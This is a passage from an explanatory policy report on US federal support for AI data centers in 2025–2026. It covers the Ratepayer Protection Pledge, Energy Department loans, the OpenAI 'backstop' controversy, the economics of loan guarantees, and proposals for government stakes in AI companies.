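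The first 800 MW looks achievable because the existing grid can supply most of it. The other 7 GW or so of computing capacity depends mostly on plants that nobody has financed or built. Analysts already saw "more potential pitfalls than promise" in the gas project in the spring, according to *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (Gearino, 2026).

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

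When a utility builds a power line or plant for a data center, it normally recovers the cost through electricity rates. If regulators spread that cost across all customers, households pay part of it, and they may still have to pay if the data center never opens.

Trump's answer was the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed at the White House on March 4, 2026. They promised to "build, bring, or buy" new generation for their data centers and to cover the full cost of the grid upgrades the centers require. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states and to pay for the power brought online for them whether or not they use it, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. The other commitments concern local hiring and lending backup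 generators to the grid in emergencies.

The deal is voluntary, although Trump had said a week earlier that it would be "mandatory," and the administration has no official tools to enforce it. Long and Behr (2026) reported in *What to know about Trump's AI deal* that a White House official argued the companies would comply because they need many government approvals. But most of those approvals come from state and local governments, which weakens both that argument and Trump's promise to get power plants approved in two to four weeks.

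The companies do have reasons to comply. Paying for electricity would hurt them far less than losing access to it, and rising household bills could turn more communities against data centers. Several companies had already made similar promises, and many states already have special rates for very large customers. Breaking the pledge would also embarrass a president whose help the companies want.

Deciding which costs a data center causes is harder. A new substation beside a campus clearly serves that campus, but a long-distance line may also serve thousands of other customers. Michael Jacobs of the Union of Concerned Scientists estimated that customers in seven states would pay at least $3.1 billion for data center connections in a single year's grid plan. That plan predates the pledge, so the estimate shows the size of the problem but is not evidence that the pledge was broken. The pledge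 also does not cover the higher prices that other buyers pay for turbines and copper because of data center demand.

The Ohio campus will be an early test of the pledge. SB Energy did not sign it, but the Energy Department says the project complies, and OpenAI has promised that Ohio customers will not pay for the upgrades. The new permitting law, BAAJA, may matter more than either assurance, because the rules federal regulators write under BAAJA will determine how much of the pledge becomes enforceable.

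### Federal loans to power companies

While Trump was asking technology companies to pay for their own power, the Energy Department was lending power companies large sums to increase supply. The three loans below appear on *Powering America's AI Future*, the department's web page about its help for data centers, but some are more closely connected to data centers than others.

| Borrower | Amount | What it pays for | Connection to data centers |
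|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation | $1 billion | Restart of the Crane nuclear plant, Pennsylvania | Direct, through a contract with Microsoft |
| Holtec | $1.52 billion | Restart of the Palisades nuclear plant, Michigan | Indirect, through added supply |
| Georgia Power and Alabama Power | $26.5 billion | More than 16 GW of power | Partial, since they serve all kinds of customers |

Crane, the former Three Mile Island plant, is the clearest case. Constellation is restarting it under a 20-year deal with Microsoft, which wants the power to offset what its data centers use. The companies made that deal in 2024, more than a year before the federal loan closed, so the loan helped finance a project that already had a wealthy customer.

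Biden's Energy Department approved the Palisades loan in 2024, and the department has paid it out under Trump. Rural electric cooperatives have contracted to buy the plant's power. Data centers benefit only in that the region will have more electricity.

The loan package for Georgia Power and Alabama Power, two subsidiaries of Southern Company, is more than ten times as large as the other two loans combined. The department says the package will save the utilities' customers $7 billion. Data centers are an important source of new demand in Georgia, but the utilities also supply homes and factories, and no fixed share of the loan is set aside for serving any of these groups.

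The companies have to repay these loans, and a regulated utility with millions of customers is a fairly safe borrower. Taxpayers still carry the risk of default, and cheap federal credit can lower the price a data center pays for electricity. A technology company could therefore keep its pledge in full and still benefit from federal lending.

### Local opposition and Trump's defense

Opposition to data centers grew during 2026 and crossed party lines. In July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on building them. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered a pause on new projects over concerns about the grid and said that developers had "basically dug their own grave." Pennsylvania added environmental rules in August.

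Residents object most often to higher electricity bills and to the water that some cooling systems consume. OpenAI says that the Ohio campus will recirculate its cooling water and use about as much water as an office building with a similar number of people. Power plants need water too. Van Brimmer (2026) reported in *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border* that developers plan six very large data centers along the Georgia–South Carolina border. These would rely on power plants that draw from the Savannah River, which has raised concerns about the whole watershed.

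Air pollution is also a concern in Pike County. Oil & Gas Watch calculated that the first phase of gas generation could emit more than 9 million tons of greenhouse gases a year and nearly 2,400 tons of pollutants that harm health. The county already has one of the highest cancer rates in Ohio. Defenders of the project can point out that the land is an old industrial site and that residents badly want jobs.

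Trump made the economic case for data centers in a radio interview that aired on August 23. He said communities that refuse one are "making a mistake" because the projects bring jobs and "tremendous tax revenue." Deutscher (2026) noted in *Trump defends AI data center buildout amid pushback* that most of the jobs are temporary. OpenAI expects 35,000 construction jobs in Ohio but only 2,500 permanent ones. The permanent jobs, with an average salary of about $110,000, would still be a major gain for a rural county. The tax revenue depends on what local officials negotiate, as Pike County's proposed exemption shows.

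Trump also said that AI companies were "making their own power plants." Some are, including at Stargate's site in Shackelford County, Texas. At Portsmouth, the largest project his administration has promoted, the first phase would run mostly on the existing grid, and the Commerce Department would own part of the power plants built later.

Trump's tone was harsher on September 14, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for more government oversight of AI. He wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against "AI and Data Centers" and said that only China was happy about it, according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He offered no evidence of a conspiracy. He treated worries about dangerous AI and complaints about data centers as one campaign, although a Texas governor worried about blackouts and an AI executive worried about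 rogue software want different things. Trump defended the buildout even though midterm elections were less than two months away and many voters opposed new data centers.

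## Bailouts, guarantees and ownership stakes

Trump said in January 2025 that the government was not putting any money into Stargate. That November, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the federal government might guarantee loans for AI chips, and the administration ruled this out within two days. By June 2026 Trump was openly interested in giving the public part ownership of OpenAI and its competitors.

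### The "backstop" remark

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told The Wall Street Journal on November 5, 2025, that OpenAI could pay for its infrastructure with help from banks, private equity firms and the government, which might provide "the backstop, the guarantee" for the loans. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied, "Exactly," according to a letter that Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, sent to Altman. Friar also said a guarantee could "drop the cost of the financing," according to Common Dreams' *Warning Against Taxpayer Bailout for Big Tech, Critics Fume*.

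Friar soon backed down and wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop. She said the word had obscured her point that industry and government both had to help build industrial capacity, which is a much vaguer idea than the one she had just agreed to.

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on November 6 by promising "no federal bailout for AI." He said at least five American companies were developing frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and "if one fails, others will take its place." He said the administration wanted to make permits and power generation easier without raising household electricity rates. He also doubted anyone had really asked for a bailout, according to CNBC's *Trump AI czar Sacks says ‘no federal bailout for AI’*.

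Altman posted his own denial within hours. He wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" and that "if we get it wrong, that's on us" (Tom's Hardware, *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements*, 2025). On November 7, administration officials said they had no plans to consider a financial backstop for AI companies (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

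Sacks ruled out a bailout, which rescues a company that would otherwise fail. Only the officials, who spoke anonymously, directly rejected Friar's idea of a guarantee agreed in advance for a company that was still growing. Neither his statement nor theirs binds the government.

### What OpenAI had asked for

Nine days before Friar's interview, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), had sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy a list of requests for federal help.

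| Request | Who would receive the help | Benefit to AI data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Wider tax credit | Chip suppliers, makers of grid parts and AI servers, and AI data centers | Direct |
| Grants, shared costs, loans or loan guarantees | Manufacturers of grid parts and producers of materials such as copper and rare earths | Indirect, through faster and cheaper supplies |
| Federal loans and grants for transmission | Builders of power lines | Indirect |
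| National reserve of raw materials | Domestic producers | Indirect |

In 2022, Congress created a tax credit, the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, to bring chip factories back to the United States. It is worth 35 percent of a company's qualifying investment, and OpenAI suggested that the administration work with Congress to extend it to AI data centers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025).

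Altman's denial is consistent with the October letter about guarantees, because Lehane requested them for manufacturers, not data centers. Altman said that helping the supply chain was "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI," according to PYMNTS, a financial news site. Warren had blurred this distinction in a letter to the White House (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), writing that OpenAI wanted guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act that could prop up its own data center investments. Lehane had proposed using that law for manufacturers and raw materials.

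But in a September white paper, OpenAI had gone further and recommended federal loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips at scale, PYMNTS reported, citing Bloomberg. That is close to what Friar said in November, so her remark looks less like a slip than a statement of a policy that OpenAI dropped once the public noticed it.

The tax credit would also help OpenAI a great deal by subsidizing data centers, which it needs most. Although Altman could reasonably say that the credit picks no winners, since any company that builds a data center could use it, the subsidy would be very large. If all of a $10 billion data center qualified, its owner would save $3.5 billion in tax. At Stargate's sites, Oracle or SoftBank would usually claim the credit, and OpenAI would benefit only if they passed some of it on through lower rent.

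### What a loan guarantee costs

A loan guarantee can lower a company's interest payments even though the government pays nothing when it signs. Suppose a company can borrow $10 billion for a data center at 9 percent interest. If the government promised to repay the lenders should the company default, they might accept 6 percent, which would cut the company's annual interest from $900 million to $600 million.

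A loan guarantee shifts the risk of default from lenders to taxpayers. If a $10 billion loan has a 10 percent chance of default, and the government could recover half of the money by selling the buildings and chips, its expected loss is 10 percent of $5 billion, or $500 million. It could charge the company a fee to cover this.

The tax credit on the same data center would cost $3.5 billion, seven times as much, and the government would pay it even if the project succeeded. By this measure, the tax credit that OpenAI openly requested could cost the government more than the help Altman said the company did not want.

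The average loss of $500 million doesn't reflect the main danger of a guarantee, though. The government would lose either nothing or about $5 billion on this loan. If it guaranteed ten such loans to AI companies, a collapse in demand for AI could make all ten fail together and cost $50 billion. The loss would probably be larger, because used AI chips would sell for very little in such a slump.

### Financial support under Trump's order

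Four months before Sacks made his promise, Trump had already directed the Commerce Secretary to "launch an initiative to provide financial support" for Qualifying Projects, which include large AI data centers. The directive, in Section 3 of Executive Order 14318 on data center permits (July 2025), allows for loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, in which the government promises to buy what a project produces. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) listed this initiative first among the order's provisions.

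Section 3 is compatible with a promise not to rescue failing companies, but it is much harder to reconcile with the officials' statement that a backstop was not under consideration, because a loan guarantee is a backstop. Trump has not publicly withdrawn section 3.

Commerce does not appear to have launched the initiative by early December 2026. The order sets no deadline for it, and everything in the order is "subject to the availability of appropriations," according to the text in the Federal Register. That condition matters because, under a 1990 budget law, an agency generally needs money from Congress to cover a guarantee's expected cost before issuing it, and Trump can't provide that money by executive order.

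He also told agencies to identify existing programs that could help. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expected these to include Energy Department loan guarantees, the Export-Import Bank and incentives under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories. An agency could use such a program for a data center project without mentioning section 3. The Energy Department's loans to power companies already help data centers indirectly.

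### Whether AI companies are too big to fail

Later in November 2025, Sacks wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession, which some people took as an argument for a bailout. On November 25 he said he was "puzzled" by that reading, still opposed a bailout and did not believe one was needed, according to Stocktwits' *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts*.

His economic point was reasonable. He cited a report that AI investment accounted for about half of the growth in US gross domestic product (GDP) in the first half of 2025. If the economy grows by 2 percent, half of that growth is one percentage point. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* gave a similar figure, estimating that AI investment and the extra spending by people whose shares had risen together added more than a point. Fortune (2025) reported that Deutsche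 Bank thought the country would be close to recession without AI investment. It is still unclear how much of the money goes to imported equipment, which adds nothing to US output.

The recession remark exposes a gap in Sacks's earlier reasoning. Anthropic or Google can take over OpenAI's customers if OpenAI alone fails, but if investors lose faith in AI as a whole, all five companies could be in trouble at once, with no healthy competitor to step in. Even then, the government could support households and the wider economy through tax cuts or unemployment benefits and let the companies' investors take their losses. But it would face much more pressure to help the companies than after a single failure.

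In her November 2025 letter to Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, Warren suggested that OpenAI might be entangling itself with the economy so that the government would have no choice but to step in. She asked the two men what help they were planning. The White House did not reply, according to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026).

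In her January letter to Altman, Warren compared OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of spending commitments over eight years with the company's own revenue projections and found a gap of up to $300 billion. This estimate is rough because she left out both the $90 billion of revenue that OpenAI expected in 2026 and 2027, which would narrow the gap, and its other costs, which would widen it. Her stronger point was that OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for it, so its failure would also hurt firms such as Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and their lenders.

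The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the bailout has already begun. Its *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists federal investments in AI companies, tax breaks, section 3 of Trump's order, government purchases of AI, help with foreign sales, and the $1 billion loan for the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Several of these are subsidies, but most do not meet the institute's own definition of a bailout, which is support that prevents a collapse. Neither Microsoft nor the plant's owner was close to collapse.

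Others deny that any AI company is too big to fail. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Barack Obama, said that AI companies are "not banks," according to TechStory. When a large bank fails, depositors and other banks can lose money they need the next day, and the panic spreads. A failed technology company's engineers find other jobs, and its creditors can sell its equipment. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, argued that such failures are healthy for Silicon Valley. He also quoted the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who thought public money was a natural conclusion if leaders really believe that the race with China is existential.

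Hashim's argument is difficult for this administration because Trump has made "global AI dominance" national policy, and a president who believes in that goal may not want a leading American developer to go bankrupt. Furman's comparison is persuasive for a single company but weaker for a whole industry that has borrowed heavily to build the same kind of asset.

The question became more pressing in late 2026. *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that OpenAI was raising less money than it sought. As of early December, the administration does not appear to have rescued any AI developer or guaranteed one's debts. Nvidia, rather than the government, has guaranteed OpenAI's rent in Ohio. Anthropic completed its initial public offering in November, which suggests that investors doubted OpenAI in particular rather than AI as a whole, the situation in which Sacks's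 original argument is strongest.

### The Intel stake

When the administration ruled out a backstop for AI companies, it already owned shares in one of their suppliers. In August 2025, the government took a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel in exchange for billions of dollars in federal funding for American factories. Congress had intended much of this money as grants, with no shares in return.

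Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent by July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, though chip stocks in general had also done very well. Trump was so pleased that he said he "should be a stockbroker." SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that his administration has since taken stakes in nine quantum computing companies, including IBM. The administration also received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto plant closures.

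The Intel deal is an imperfect precedent for OpenAI. Intel received public money, and the government could use the CHIPS Act. The AI companies would be giving shares away, and a deal with them would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) noted in June 2026 that no legal mechanism for such a deal existed.

### Proposals for a public stake in AI companies

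The news site NOTUS reported that Altman first suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). In April 2026, OpenAI publicly proposed a "public wealth fund" that would invest in AI companies and share the proceeds with citizens.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, made a far more radical proposal on June 2. Fortune (2026) reported that his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Sanders also wants the government to have board seats at these companies and the power to block decisions that could harm Americans.

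Three days later, Trump told reporters on Air Force One that a public stake "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" and would be "a beautiful thing," according to Axios (2026). He said he had spoken to all the companies and expected people to like AI more if they shared in its success. He also said that he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on some economic questions. But their methods differ greatly, since Trump was discussing small stakes that companies would offer voluntarily.

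The Financial Times reported around the start of July that OpenAI might give the government 5 percent of its shares. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that they were very preliminary. Altman wanted other AI developers to give up similar stakes, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would, according to Tom's Hardware.

| | Intel | Altman's proposal | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
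| Government's share | 9.9% | 5% | 50% |
| What the company receives | Federal funding | No payment | No payment |
| Voluntary? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Government control | No board seat | Undecided | Voting shares and board seats |
| Status | Completed in August 2025 | Preliminary talks in July 2026 | Introduced in June 2026 |

At the $850 billion valuation that Stan gave for OpenAI, a 5 percent stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or a little over $300 per American household. That is the value of the shares, not an annual payment, and OpenAI would have no profits to distribute while it was losing money. Sanders's office valued his fund at $7 trillion and promised every American $1,000 a year. To pay that, the fund would have to distribute about 5 percent of its value annually, which would be difficult unless it sold shares or the companies became very profitable.

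Some investors saw OpenAI's offer as a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favor with the administration. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, called for sharing the wealth through taxes instead.

### How ownership could change the government's incentives

A donated stake is not a bailout, because the company gives the government shares and receives no money in return. If OpenAI failed, the government's 5 percent would become worthless, but taxpayers would have paid nothing for it and the Treasury would not have to repay the company's debts.

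A government that owns part of a company has a conflict of interest when it makes decisions about that company. In July 2026 the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. If the government held a 5 percent stake and delaying a model for safety reasons reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, the public would lose more than $4 billion on paper, which would give officials a financial reason to approve the release. They would have similar reasons to treat OpenAI leniently in an antitrust case or to choose it over a competitor for a federal contract.

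Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a free-market group, told The Financial Express that deals modeled on Intel's would make the government "more focused on ensuring that its investment pays off" than on protecting the public interest. The same incentive could lead to a bailout later. If millions of households received payments from a fund invested heavily in AI companies, politicians would find it much harder to let those companies collapse.

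Owning shares in OpenAI alone would give the government a reason to favor it over its competitors. Supporters can answer that the government already has an interest in corporate profits, because it taxes them at 21 percent, and that a 5 percent stake adds little to that. But the tax applies to every profitable company, so it gives the government no reason to prefer one over another. Altman's plan to include all the leading developers would reduce the favoritism, though new companies outside the fund would still be at a disadvantage, and the government would have a larger interest in the success of the whole industry.

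Sacks worries more about what the government would do to the companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* reports that he left his post in March 2026 because his time as a special government employee had run out, not over a policy disagreement, and that he remained a White House adviser. In June he warned that nationalizing AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. He feared that officials could use AI to watch citizens, enforce political conformity and withhold benefits from people who disobeyed.

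That danger depends on how much control comes with the shares. A 5 percent stake without votes would give officials little power beyond what they already have as regulators and customers, whereas Sanders's 50 percent stake would let them direct the companies. Sanders sees that power as a safeguard against harmful decisions by executives. Sacks objects that a future government could misuse it, a risk that rules about today's officials cannot fully address.

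Trump and the AI companies do not appear to have announced an agreement on public stakes by early December 2026. A deal may also have become harder because Anthropic now has public shareholders, and its directors would have to explain to them why they were giving away part of the company.
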